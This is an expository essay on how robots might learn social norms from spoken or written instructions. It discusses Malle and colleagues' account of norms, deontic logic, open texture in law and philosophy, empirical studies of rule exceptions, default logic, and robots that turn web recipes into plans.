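# Teaching robots norms by written and spoken instruction

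## What is a norm, and what does an instruction leave for the robot to settle?

Teaching robots norms by instruction means giving them rules of conduct in ordinary spoken or written language, so that no engineer has to program each behaviour by hand. A robot that works among people in a hospital, a shop or a home needs many such rules, including when to wait, whom to let pass and what to leave alone. Stating a rule is the most direct way to pass it on, but Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) argued in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that an instruction will always leave open both the situation in which a norm applies and the action it concerns. The meaning of this claim depends on how they define a norm.

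### What makes something a norm

Malle and colleagues define a norm as "an instruction to (not) perform action A in context C". For it to be a norm, enough members of a community must follow the instruction and demand that each other follow it. The norm's prevalence is the share of members who follow it, and its normative demand is how strongly they insist on it. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017) write in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* that "enough" typically means a majority, though the threshold may vary with the type of norm and the community. The definition doesn't include punishment, since a community could keep up a norm without sanctioning anyone.

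The context includes the place, the time, the kind of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role. Actions include bodily and mental acts, omissions, and bringing about some outcome.

The demand condition separates norms from preferences, goals and collective habits. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't insist that others do, so this is only a widespread preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm, because people expect it of each other. A robot that only counted how many people do something would miss the difference. Values such as fairness, freedom and dignity are broader than norms because they bear on many actions across many contexts, while a norm ties an action to a particular context.

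A draft of *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* explains that "instruction" in the definition sometimes means one person literally instructing another and sometimes a self-instruction that moves a person to act. A norm can therefore exist without anyone stating it. A spoken order also need not express a norm. If one nurse tells a robot to hum while it works, and nobody else in the building wants this, the robot has an instruction but there is no norm. On the 2019 account, an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that the community follows and demands the behaviour, and tries to do it for that reason. A robot that is quiet only because its loudspeaker is broken is not complying with a norm.

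Norms come in at least three kinds. A prescription requires an action, a prohibition forbids it and a permission allows it. In a robot's planning software, prescriptions create goals, permissions confirm goals the robot already has, and prohibitions stop it from pursuing a goal if doing so would involve a forbidden action or outcome. Norms also vary in how strongly they require or forbid something. English has phrases ranging from "it is suggested" to "it is required", and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on their order. The more strongly a norm is demanded, the more people tend to follow it, but not always. For instance, people may go on insisting on a norm that fewer and fewer of them follow.

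Their preliminary research also suggests how much context matters. They asked people to state the prescriptions that applied to everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people mentioned applied to only one context. If that holds up, a robot that gets the context wrong will usually have the wrong norm. The top eight norms for the scenes had prevalence rates between 94% and 21%. These rates seem to reflect how many participants named a norm rather than how many people follow it, so the 21% may not conflict with the definition of a norm as something most people comply with.

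### Two ways to write a norm down

In an invented example used from here on, a nurse in a care home tells a robot, "Be quiet when a resident is resting."

Malle and colleagues use the letter D to mark the kind of norm. Their first notation is C → D(A), or "if C then D(A)". For example, if a resident is resting, then the robot must be quiet. Their second is D(A, C), which makes the norm a single relation between being quiet and a resident's resting. They lean towards the second because the arrow has unattractive properties when one reasons about duties, though they offer it only as "an alternative formulation". They cite a 1963 paper by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm for the details.

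The simplest problem is that the arrow stands for the material conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. So when no resident is resting, "if a resident is resting, the robot must be quiet" and "if a resident is resting, the robot must sing" are both true.

Chisholm's puzzle goes deeper. It has four sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. There is nothing contradictory about this story. Now write O for "it ought to be that", g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them":

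1. O(g)
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O(¬t)
4. ¬g

Lines 1 and 2 yield O(t). Lines 3 and 4 yield O(¬t). So Jones ought to tell them and ought not to, a combination that standard deontic logic (the usual logic of obligation and permission) rules out. Rewriting line 2 as g → O(t) gives the two conditionals the same form and removes the contradiction. But then line 2 follows from line 4 alone, so it adds nothing. As in the earlier example of the robot singing, a conditional counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* makes this point about a parallel case of a broken promise.

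The puzzle concerns duties that arise only once someone has broken another duty. A care-home robot could easily have such duties. For example, it ought not to wake anyone, but if it has woken someone, it ought to apologise.

One way to avoid this problem is to make the condition a second argument of the operator, as in O(t/g). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a system, by Carmo and Jones (2002), which keeps the sentences consistent and independent of one another. The encyclopedia also raises objections, including that the system derives both "ideal" and "actual" obligations without making clear which should guide action. So D(A, C) is a better starting point than the arrow, but it isn't a complete logic.

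The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright had a plainer reason for the same choice. He had earlier tried to build conditional duties from a one-place "ought" and the arrow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* counts as a failure. In *Deontic Logic*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives, he compares two word orders. "Should it rain, then one ought to shut the window" describes when a duty exists, while "One ought to, should it rain, shut the window" can itself lay down the norm. In the second version, the norm exists even in dry weather, and only the action depends on the rain. On this reading, the nurse's robot is under its norm all day, even when everyone is awake, which matters if it is planning at noon whether to vacuum at two.

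Malle and colleagues represent degrees of demand by letting D range from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed). They also mention a proposal to represent prevalence as a confidence interval around that value. Neither the value nor the interval helps determine what goes into C and A.

### The claim

Malle and colleagues write that learning norms from instruction is challenging, not least because "the preconditions (context) and the action will always be underspecified". They acknowledge that robots have had some success learning recipes from written text and actions from spoken commands. They see the same difficulty in norms that engineers program in beforehand, which they count as instruction in a broad sense. A robot that knows "if C then A" must still "identify the instances in which C holds and select the specific form of A".

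The claim has two parts, and a robot can fail at either. It might be able to keep quiet but not notice that someone is asleep, or it might notice but stop in the doorway with its fan still running.

The word "always" appears in a passing remark in a survey of ways machines might learn norms, and no experiment or worked-out argument supports it. If the remark means only that words never specify every detail of an action, it is hard to deny and not very worrying, since people routinely manage with incomplete instructions. The stronger claim, which is worth testing, is that the robot must get some of the missing details right and has no good way to work them out.

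There is some evidence that an agent can usually follow a norm once it has been told what the norm is. *NormGym* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can work out the norms of the agents around them. When researchers told one current model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the true norm, its joint success rate rose to 90.7%, and *NormGym* attributes the difficulty mainly to acquiring the norm. This result probably overstates somewhat how well instruction works, because a benchmark can present contexts and actions far more clearly than a care home does.

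Designers can also remove part of the problem in advance. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), a humanoid robot called Pepper stores each norm as a context, an action and a mark for obligatory, forbidden or permissible. The actions, such as "talk", come from a set that the designers fixed from the start, so the robot has much less left to select.

### Underspecified, ambiguous or vague

Underspecification here means that an instruction leaves out something the agent must settle before it can act correctly. This differs from ambiguity, although people often call it that, and the two need different repairs. A word is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, as "bat" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts this with the case of a man who has three sisters and says he will visit one of them. His meaning is clear, but nobody can tell which city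 he is going to. "Aunt" likewise has one meaning, which covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister.

The entry's most useful example for robotics is an order of filet mignon. The words don't specify whether the meat should be cooked or raw, so the hearer infers this from the setting. A customer would be annoyed to get raw meat in a restaurant but not at a butcher's, even though the sentence means the same in both places.

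Vagueness is different again. Its usual sign is borderline cases, as with "bald", where some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not.

One short sentence can contain all of this. In American usage "resident" also means a doctor in training, so a robot that moved between a hospital and a care home would face an ambiguity, which it could resolve by picking the right meaning. "Resting" is vague when someone is drifting off, so the robot needs a place to draw the line. "Quiet" is vague about loudness. It also leaves open whether the robot should whisper, switch to its screen or leave the room, which the word's definition doesn't settle.

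### Norms and how-to instructions

The two successes that Malle and colleagues cite need careful interpretation, because a recipe isn't a norm by their own definition. It is a how-to instruction that gives the steps for making pancakes but doesn't establish whether anyone must, may or must not make them.

Grammar doesn't reliably show the difference. In *On Norms In General*, also in the Gifford Archives, von Wright compares two conditionals, "If you want to make the hut habitable you ought to heat it" and "If the dog barks don't run". The first concerns the means to an end and presupposes that the hearer wants that end. He calls such directions "technical norms", using "norm" more widely than the 2019 definition does. The second prescribes what to do if a certain thing happens, and it can hold whatever the hearer wants. The person who forbids running may well be thinking of how to avoid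 dog bites, but the order could stand even if running had no connection with being bitten.

Malle and colleagues call recipes "analogous to cooking norms" but don't explain the analogy. Presumably they mean that a recipe, like a norm, directs an agent to act in a certain way at a certain point and leaves much of the action open. "Stir the batter" doesn't specify which tool to use, how fast to stir or when to stop. Unlike a norm, a recipe has no community insisting that people follow it, so a cook who skips a step may spoil the pancakes but breaks no rule. The cook also decides when to use the recipe. A robot's ability to follow recipes is therefore decent evidence that it can select the specific form of A, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise C.

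The two kinds of instruction can combine. A leaflet explaining how to wash hands is a how-to instruction, and a care home's rule that staff must wash their hands that way before meals is a norm that includes the leaflet's instructions.

### What the nurse's sentence leaves open

"Be quiet when a resident is resting" is about as plain as instructions get. These are some of the things that the robot would still have to settle about "resting":

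- Does it cover only sleep, or also lying awake with closed eyes, dozing in front of the television, or reading in an armchair after lunch?
- Which resident, and how near? At most hours somebody in the building is resting, so on a literal reading the robot might hardly ever make a sound.
- When does the rest begin and end? A resident may stir and turn over. The timetable may show a rest hour while everyone is up playing cards.
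- What are the exceptions, the cases that fit the stated context but in which the robot should not follow the norm? A fire is an obvious one. A resident who asked for a wake-up call at three is a less obvious one.

"Quiet" is no easier. Von Wright offers a little help in *The Analysis of Norms*, from the same lectures, where he treats a norm about an ongoing activity as a pair of norms about single acts. "Smoking prohibited" orders a smoker to stop and forbids everyone else to start. Being quiet would then mean ending any noise under way and starting none. That still leaves:

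- Should the robot fall silent, whisper, or put its words on a screen?
- What about its wheels, its fan and the vacuum cleaner? It could stop, slow down or go and work elsewhere, and a robot that stops may be blocking a corridor.
- How quiet is quiet enough, and should the robot judge this where it stands or at the resident's ear?
- Is the norm about the robot's own noise only, or should it also shut the door and ask visitors to lower their voices? Since actions include bringing about outcomes, the definition allows either.

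The sentence doesn't specify how strong the normative demand is either. It could express a firm house rule or one nurse's wish that afternoon, and the robot would need to know which before weighing it against the need to help a resident calling from the next room.

The robot also has to interpret "resting" and "quiet" together, because how quiet it should be depends on how the person is resting. Even a whisper may be too loud for someone who is asleep. If someone is doing a crossword to rest, switching off the vacuum cleaner is probably enough, and a robot that answered questions only on its screen would be a nuisance.

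## Is an instruction always incomplete?

The nurse could settle many of these points by explaining that "resting" means asleep in bed, that "quiet" means no speech and no vacuuming on the same corridor, and that a fire overrides all of this. But the "always" in the claim by Malle and colleagues implies that something would still be missing however much she said. Four arguments from philosophy and computer science could support this, though the one that most easily establishes "always" probably proves too much.

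### What the speaker takes for granted

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people who talk to each other expect cooperation, which includes giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more. In one of his examples, a driver beside a stalled car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't add that the garage is probably open and sells petrol, because the driver can work that out. Applied to instructions, the argument runs:

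1. A cooperative speaker doesn't tell hearers what they already know or can easily infer.
2. Much of what an agent needs in order to follow an instruction is, for a human hearer, knowledge of this sort.
3. So speakers will leave much of it out.

This seems right about how people talk. Malle and colleagues add that people seldom put norms into words at all. Few laws appear on signs, and spoken instructions may be even rarer.

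But the argument explains omissions by the hearer's ability to fill them in. Between two nurses, "be quiet when a resident is resting" may leave nothing important open. A gap appears when the speaker overestimates the hearer, as someone might when talking to a robot as if it were a colleague. By Grice's principle, a nurse who knows how little the robot knows should tell it more. A longer instruction could therefore close these gaps one by one, so the argument supports the claim that instructions are usually incomplete, but not that they always are.

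Grice noticed, though, that saying more can mislead, because hearers look for a point in surplus information. If the nurse names fire as an exception, a careful listener may conclude that a flood isn't one.

### Exceptions that nobody can finish listing

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, raised a problem that adding detail to an instruction doesn't obviously fix. His paper *Circumscription* (1980) discusses the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowing boat that holds two. A person who hears the puzzle assumes that the boat works. To state this assumption in full, you would have to say that the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken, and that they fit each other. However many conditions you list, somebody can think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

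He was concerned with whether an action will succeed. The parallel argument for norms concerns whether the agent should do it:

1. A complete statement of a norm would list every exception.
2. In an open world, where new kinds of situation can turn up, someone can always describe an exception that a given list lacks.
3. So no list that a person could finish would make the statement complete.

The second premise is plausible for a care home. Fire and the wake-up call are not the only cases to cover, since a resident may choke while her neighbour sleeps, or a blind visitor may be about to walk into the silent robot. But the premise fails for closed worlds. The rules of chess list everything that bears on whether a move is legal, and a designer can do the same for a simulated room with four objects. Keeping a robot to a few known contexts, as Malle and colleagues suggest, shortens the list but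 doesn't make it complete in a building where people fall ill.

The first premise is weaker. "Unless there is a good enough reason not to" covers every exception in a few words. If the nurse added it, her instruction would be complete in a sense, but useless to a robot that can't recognise a good reason. The robot needs judgement rather than a longer list of exceptions. People manage without such a list too. McCarthy concluded that reasoners need a disciplined way to jump to conclusions, which is to assume that the only obstacles are those the known facts imply. Malle and colleagues also doubt that people store a norm's context as a long string of conditions joined by "and". They find it more plausible that people use the features present to estimate how likely it is that the context holds.

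### Words that meet unfamiliar cases

Even a short list of exceptions has to use words, and the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that no definition of a word for things in the world can cover every possible case. In *Verifiability* (1945) he asked what we would say about a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or one that died and came back to life. Our use of "cat" doesn't settle these cases, because nobody has needed it to. He called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. A more exact definition would make "pink" less vague, but no definition of "gold" can rule out future borderline cases, even though it may have none today.

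H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy. His best-known example, from 1958, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. According to Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Hart thought the ban plainly covers an ordinary car but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy automobiles. He reasoned that a rule for many occasions must use general words, which get their settled meaning from familiar cases, so sooner or later an unfamiliar case arises that the wording doesn't decide. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart says we could settle every case beforehand if the world had a finite number of features and we knew them all and every way they could combine. So his argument, like McCarthy's, depends on an open world.

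An engineer might respond by defining "resting" as lying in bed with closed eyes for ten minutes. This definition settles far more cases, but it gets some of them wrong. It excludes a nap in an armchair and includes a resident who has lost consciousness, when the robot should sound a loud alarm. A longer definition can remove doubt about what a rule covers and still leave the robot behaving wrongly.

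Open texture implies that every instruction is incomplete in the sense that it leaves some possible situation undecided, but an instruction can still settle other situations completely. Nobody doubts, for example, that a resident asleep in bed at two in the morning is resting. Hart insisted on this core of clear cases, and most of a robot's working day may fall inside it.

Lon Fuller replied in the same year that a rule's wording doesn't settle even the core cases. Suppose local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but Fuller expected readers to feel that the ban doesn't apply to it, because the ban exists to keep visitors safe or undisturbed. In another of his cases, which is closer to the care home, a rule makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One passenger, waiting at three in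 the morning for a delayed train, has nodded off sitting upright. Another man has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. A robot with a perfect sleep detector would pick out the passenger, though the other man seems to be the person the rule was meant for.

If Fuller is right, the words of an instruction are never enough by themselves, however precise they are. But his argument allows that the words together with their purpose might be enough.

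### Rules that could mean anything

Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) uses an ordinary case. A teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he was going on in the same way. The teacher can point to earlier examples, but any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. The teacher can also give a rule for applying the first rule, but the pupil may misunderstand that too. Wittgenstein states the resulting paradox as "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action can be interpreted as following the rule.

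Saul Kripke sharpened this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) by inventing a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57  
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out 68 + 57. He asks what makes 125 the right answer, given what the person meant by "plus" until now. Every past sum fits "quus" equally well, a rule that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. An instruction in the person's head would itself need interpreting. The person's dispositions don't help either, because they don't cover very large numbers and they include a tendency to make mistakes. Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact settles which rule the person meant. In the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, we count someone as meaning "plus" when their answers agree with those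 of the community.

A robot could do the same with the nurse's norm. It could stay silent in rooms 1 to 56 and then sing in room 57, where the resident is also asleep, because it had taken "quiet" to include singing in that room.

This argument is too general to support Malle and colleagues. "Add two" is about as well specified as an instruction can be. If it is incomplete, then so is every other instruction, in closed worlds as well as open ones, and "underspecified" no longer separates a careless instruction from a careful one. Wittgenstein also probably did not accept the paradox. He goes on to say that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and that shows in what people do, and John McDowell (1984) used this passage against Kripke. The argument does support a more modest conclusion, that an instruction works only on a hearer who is already inclined to follow it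 as the community does. A robot therefore needs to get that inclination from somewhere other than the instruction.

### Exceptions in a queue

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often ordinary norms have unstated exceptions, and on whether people agree about them. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the norm against queue-jumping, which most people could state in a few words. They recruited 407 people online and kept 301 after attention checks. The 25 scenarios described people who wanted to skip a queue at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, and participants answered yes or no to whether this was acceptable. They also rated how much better or worse off the queue-jumper and the people waiting would be, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

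Acceptance varied widely, although people applying the norm as stated would have rejected nearly every request. Each percentage below is 100% minus an average from the appendix, read as the share of people who answered no.

| Person at the deli | Wants to buy something? | Accepted by about |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic who urgently needs sugar | Yes | 89% |
| Customer who dropped a soup spoon and needs another | No | 85% |
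| Customer who wants more tap water | No | 56% |
| Customer with questions about next week's catering order | No | 31% |
| Customer who has fasted for 24 hours for a medical procedure | Yes | 31% |
| Customer who wants another soda | Yes | 31% |
| Customer who wants a sandwich | Yes | 21% |

The fractions fit about 400 respondents rather than 301, so they may include people who failed the attention checks, but the pattern is still clear. Awad and colleagues tested the obvious longer rule, that people may skip the queue if they aren't after its main service. The table shows that this rule fails in both directions. Most people would let the diabetic skip the queue even though she wants to buy something, and most would refuse the catering customer, who isn't there to buy anything.

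Participants seem to have had reasons for their answers. Of all their ratings, the one about everyone doing the same was most closely related to whether they accepted the request. How much they thought the queue-jumper would gain made little difference within a scenario. In a short paper with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that a model built on such judgements predicts people's answers better than standard machine-learning methods. Unstated exceptions therefore follow a pattern that a machine could partly learn, at least for one norm and a set of features that researchers chose. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a related study with 403 participants and a fourth location, a classroom. The study varied how long the person would delay the queue, how badly off they would be if they had to wait, and whether they were defeating the purpose of the queue.

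The tap water case points to a different kind of gap. When people split almost evenly, the instruction doesn't cover the case because the community has no settled view, so there is no right answer for a robot to find. The study's participants also had an easier task than a robot would, because they read why each person wanted to go first, while a robot at a deli counter would see only someone walking to the front.

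### Letter against purpose

Awad and colleagues asked whether breaking the norm was acceptable, while Struchiner and colleagues asked whether someone had broken the rule at all, which is what Hart and Fuller disagreed about. In their first study, 272 volunteers read that a restaurant had banned dogs to spare customers a nuisance, and each judged four of eight cases. 96% thought a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and 90% thought a quiet dog that could pass for a toy did too. Only 27% thought a robot dog broke it, though participants rated it as far more of a bother than the quiet dog. Participants were split on a guide dog, with 48% saying it broke the rule.

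Their second study, with 200 volunteers, separated wording from purpose more cleanly. Take a household rule against wearing shoes indoors, which exists to keep the floor clean. Brand-new shoes break the wording but not the purpose. Muddy bare feet do the opposite. Across four such rules, the estimated chance that a participant would see a violation was:

- 93% when the act went against both wording and purpose
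- 62% when it went against the wording only
- 22% when it went against the purpose only
- 4% when it went against neither

People with legal training answered in much the same way. The one rule that didn't fit the pattern was the ban on vehicles in the park. The researchers had used a toy car as their example of a harmless vehicle, and most participants apparently didn't consider it a vehicle.

The results so far favour Hart, but two further studies make the advantage of wording look less stable. The third study used 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates a text message under a law against texting at the wheel, and asked each of its 175 participants only one question. Judgements about whether the person broke the rule now correlated about as strongly with blameworthiness (0.61) as with the wording (0.55). The fourth study returned to clear cases, with 364 people. Acts against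 the wording alone and acts against the purpose alone scored about the same as violations, at 3.46 and 3.54 out of 7. When participants also had to say whether the person was to blame, acts against the wording scored 4.58 and acts against the purpose 3.45. It seems that people apply the wording more strictly when they can register blame separately, and that otherwise they let blame influence their judgement about the rule.

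The participants were volunteers recruited through social media, many of them lawyers or law students, and the researchers note that they didn't check whether the breaches of wording they used were as serious as the breaches of purpose. Still, the results suggest that a robot that followed only a rule's wording, or only its purpose, would depart from what many people take the rule to be. The 48% who thought the guide dog broke the rule don't necessarily want it out of the restaurant. People can consistently think that an act breaks a rule and that someone should do it anyway, and the second judgement matters more for a robot deciding how to behave.

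### Norms that hold unless something is known against them

Logicians have a reply to the qualification problem that doesn't require a finished list. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980) Raymond Reiter introduced rules that license a conclusion as long as nothing known rules it out. The nurse's norm, with fire as its exception, becomes:

Resting(r) : M ¬FireAlarm / MustBeQuiet

The part before the colon is the condition the robot must know to be true, here that resident r is resting. M means "it is consistent to assume", so the middle part requires that the robot's beliefs be consistent with there being no fire alarm. If both conditions hold, the robot may conclude what follows the slash.

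Suppose the robot knows only that Ada is resting. Nothing it believes implies a fire alarm, so it concludes that it must be quiet. With an ordinary conditional that included "no fire alarm" among its conditions, the robot would first have to prove that there was no alarm. If the alarm then sounds, the robot can no longer consistently assume that there is none, so the rule stops applying and the robot withdraws the conclusion. Standard logic doesn't allow this, because adding a fact can never remove a conclusion.

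Further exceptions don't require new rules. The designer can put a general term in the middle, "M ¬Exception", and state separately that fire alarms and wake-up calls are exceptions. Staff can then add to the list without changing the norm.

Default logic can't generate the exceptions itself. If nobody has told the robot about choking, it will stand silently beside a choking resident, and its reasoning will be correct given the rules it has. The method also lets the robot assume that no exception applies unless it knows of one. This is sensible when the unknown fact is unlikely or unimportant, but a robot that can't hear the alarm will stay quiet. When a mistake could kill someone, the robot should check rather than assume.

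Conflicts between norms cause a different problem. Suppose that the robot must also speak when a resident calls for help, and that each default applies only if its conclusion is consistent with the robot's other beliefs. When one resident is asleep and her neighbour calls, Reiter's logic yields two acceptable sets of beliefs, one in which the robot must be quiet and one in which it must speak. The logic provides no way to choose between them, so the choice depends on normative demand.

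### Teaching what the norm is for

The other reply is to tell the robot why. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (*AI Magazine*) that machine ethics has neglected the spirit of norms, which a rigid reading often misses and which can be critical to make explicit. Using scenarios from several settings, they argue that purely data-driven methods, such as learning from rewards, are inadequate for robots that deal with people in real time. They think learning the spirit of a norm takes both common-sense inference and learning from data. Their argument rests on examples, so it gives a reason to build such a robot but no evidence that one works.

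In the care home, the nurse might say, "Be quiet when a resident is resting, so that people can sleep." The last clause gives the robot a reason not to shine its lamp into a dark bedroom, even though the lamp makes no sound. It also suggests that the noise of the robot's fan matters little near someone who is deaf.

The purpose of letting people sleep doesn't explain why a robot should wake them in a fire, however. That reason comes from a different concern, their safety. Many exceptions probably come from other concerns in this way, so a robot that perfectly understood one norm's purpose would still need to know what else people care about and how much. A norm can also have purposes at several levels. Letting people sleep is a reason against the wake-up call at three, while respecting what residents want is a reason for it, and the nurse may have had both in mind.

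A robot could combine the different concerns by imagining what the people affected would agree to. Levine et al. (2024) call the outcome of this imagined negotiation a "virtual bargain", which indicates whether breaking the rule is permissible. Ada would surely agree to a shout if the building were on fire, and she has already agreed to the wake-up call. This approach handles both cases if the robot can predict what Ada would say, but a robot that predicts badly could conclude that almost anything is permissible.

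The main argument for keeping to the letter is one that Struchiner and colleagues cite from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer: applying a rule's text is quicker and easier than working out the best result each time, and judges who try to work it out may err more often overall. The same should hold for a robot with poor judgement, which will probably do less harm by following the nurse's words, with fire and the other known exceptions built in, than by acting on its own idea of what she wanted. It can still use the purpose of the instruction to notice when a case looks wrong and call a nurse. As its judgement improves, perhaps through language models that amend written rules, it can reasonably settle more of those cases itself. Even then, staff would find it harder to predict than a robot that keeps to the wording.

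## How does a robot turn a written recipe into actions?

Recipes were one of the two partial successes that Malle and colleagues acknowledged. People write recipes for readers who already know the basics of cooking, so a robot needs another source for that knowledge. Since 2010 researchers have tried dictionaries, records of the robot's own past actions, statistics about how people phrase instructions and, more recently, language models.

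### From a web page to a plan

By 2010, wikiHow had about 45,000 how-to articles and eHow had more than 250,000. In *Understanding and Executing Instructions for Everyday Manipulation Tasks* (2010), Tenorth, Nyga and Beetz proposed that household robots look up unfamiliar tasks on these websites. They built the first stage of the system, which turns the text into "an almost working but buggy robot plan". Later stages would run the plan in simulation, find its faults and repair them.

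One of their examples is "Place the cup on the table". A parser picks out the verb, the object and the phrase "on the table". The program then looks up the words in WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning, and links the meanings to concepts in Cyc, a large store of common-sense knowledge. "Cup" could be a drinking mug or a unit of volume, so the program chooses the most probable pair of meanings for the verb and its object, given the preposition:

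P(O, A | p) = P(O | A) · P(A | p)

A is the meaning of the verb, O is the meaning of the object, and p is the preposition. Prepositions are strong clues to a verb's meaning. Taking something *from* a shelf means picking it up, while taking it *to* a table means putting it down.

The chosen concept, "putting something somewhere", has a slot for a thing and a slot for a place, so the program can detect that the text has left one of them empty. The robot can then fill it from its own records. For example, the phrase "in front of the chair" doesn't mention a table, but if the robot has often set tableware down in that part of the room, always on the same table, it can learn that rule and put the cup on that table.

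The team tested the translation on 88 training instructions and 64 new ones. The program correctly converted 80% of the training instructions and 56% of the new ones when it was given grammatical analyses prepared by hand, and 65% and 48% when it used its own parser. The paper's headline figure of 80% is a best case, which the team reached after adding 72 missing dictionary links by hand. They judged the conversions by reading them. No robot carried out the plans, because too much information was still missing and the robot's manipulation skills weren't good enough.

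A year later, *Robotic Roommates Making Pancakes* (Beetz, Klank and colleagues, 2011), from the same Munich group, described how two robots made pancakes from a seven-step wikiHow recipe. One robot fetched the bottle of pancake mix, and the other poured, waited, flipped the pancake and put it on a plate. The program turned each step into a goal. "Take the pancake mix" became the goal of having the mix in hand, so the robot could choose how to grasp it. "Wait for 3 minutes" became a pause of 180 seconds, regardless of how brown the pancake was.

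The robots could work out some things that recipes often omit. Their knowledge base listed pancake mix as perishable and refrigerators as the place for perishable goods, so they could infer where to look for the mix, although this recipe did mention the refrigerator. They recognised the bottle of mix from a picture on a shopping website.

People supplied much of the rest. The robots had no routine for pouring milk into a bottle, so the researchers left that step out of the program and added the milk themselves. They also gave the spatula a broader handle, taught the flipping movement by demonstration and wrote the formula for pouring time. They call the translation semi-automatic and the experiment a feasibility study, which seems fair. They also noticed how little the recipe contained. Web instructions rarely mention fetching things, and this one didn't give the pouring height, which affects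 whether the mix spills and whether the pancake comes out round.

### What cooks don't write down

For *Everything Robots Always Wanted to Know about Housework* (2012), Nyga and Beetz collected all 8,786 articles in wikiHow's "Food & Entertaining" category, which contained more than 130,000 sentences. After they filtered out remarks such as "Enjoy your meal", about 53,000 relevant instructions remained.

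About 100 verbs covered nearly all of these instructions, and the top 15 accounted for more than half. Adding or combining things was the most common action, with over 7,900 instructions, followed by picking up and placing (over 4,900) and filling or pouring (over 3,100). Engineers could therefore cover a lot of cooking with a fairly small library of control programs. But each verb covers many different cases. Nyga and Beetz grouped the objects of each verb by similarity and found 65 groups for flipping, 499 for cutting and 1,200 for adding.

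The instructions also leave out a lot. "Add flour and mix well" doesn't specify what to add the flour to or what to mix, let alone which tool to use or when the mixing is done. "Push the spatula under the pancake" looks more complete, since it names the tool and the target, but a robot still has to know that it should:

- hold the spatula by its handle
- push only the blade under the pancake
- keep the blade between the pancake and the pan
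- choose a spot from which it can lift the pancake safely
- hold the spatula at a suitable angle to the pan

Some of these gaps are missing objects, such as the bowl that the flour goes into. Others are missing details about how to move, such as the angle of the spatula, so a robot could identify every object correctly and still push the pancake off the pan. Nyga and Beetz's method mainly fills in missing objects.

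### Inferring the missing tool

Their method treats each verb as a small form to fill in. It works in four steps:

1. **List the roles.** Every action has action roles, the slots it needs filled. Filling something involves a theme (the stuff that moves), a goal (the container it ends up in) and a source (where it comes from).
2. **Place the words in a hierarchy.** WordNet records that milk and water are kinds of liquid and that bowls and glasses are kinds of container. From "fill milk into a bowl" and "fill a glass with water", the program can learn the general pattern of filling a container with a liquid, and then apply it to juice, which it has never met.
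3. **Learn a probability distribution over the roles.** People label example sentences with the correct meanings and roles, and the program learns which combinations go together.
4. **Find the most probable missing roles, given the stated ones.** In symbols, this is arg max P(needed roles | given roles), where "arg max" means the choice that makes the probability highest.

The milk and glass examples also show why the program needs more than word order. "Milk" and "a glass" both come right after "fill", but the milk is the theme and the glass is the goal.

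To combine clues from grammar and meaning, Nyga and Beetz used a Markov logic network, which is a set of logical formulas with a weight attached to each. One of their formulas connects the word "with" to roles:

prep_with(w₁, w₂) ∧ hasRole(w₁, r₁) ∧ hasRole(w₂, r₂)

One condition in the network is true when "with" links word w₁ to word w₂ and the two words have roles r₁ and r₂. The network contains a separate version of this condition for each pair of roles and learns a weight for each. After "fill", a noun that follows "with" is usually the theme, so the version with that role should get a high weight. After "flip", the noun is more likely to be the instrument.

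The probability of a complete interpretation x is

P(X = x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

where nᵢ(x) is the number of times formula i is true in that interpretation, wᵢ is the formula's weight, and Z is a constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. In ordinary logic, an interpretation that breaks a single rule is impossible. Here it only becomes less probable, which suits recipes, because people phrase them in all sorts of ways.

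In the instruction "Fill the sink with water", the parser finds that "sink" is the direct object and that "with" links "fill" to "water". The network infers from this that the sink is the goal and water is the theme. Nothing in the sentence has the source role, so the program adds an unnamed object in that role and computes its most probable type.

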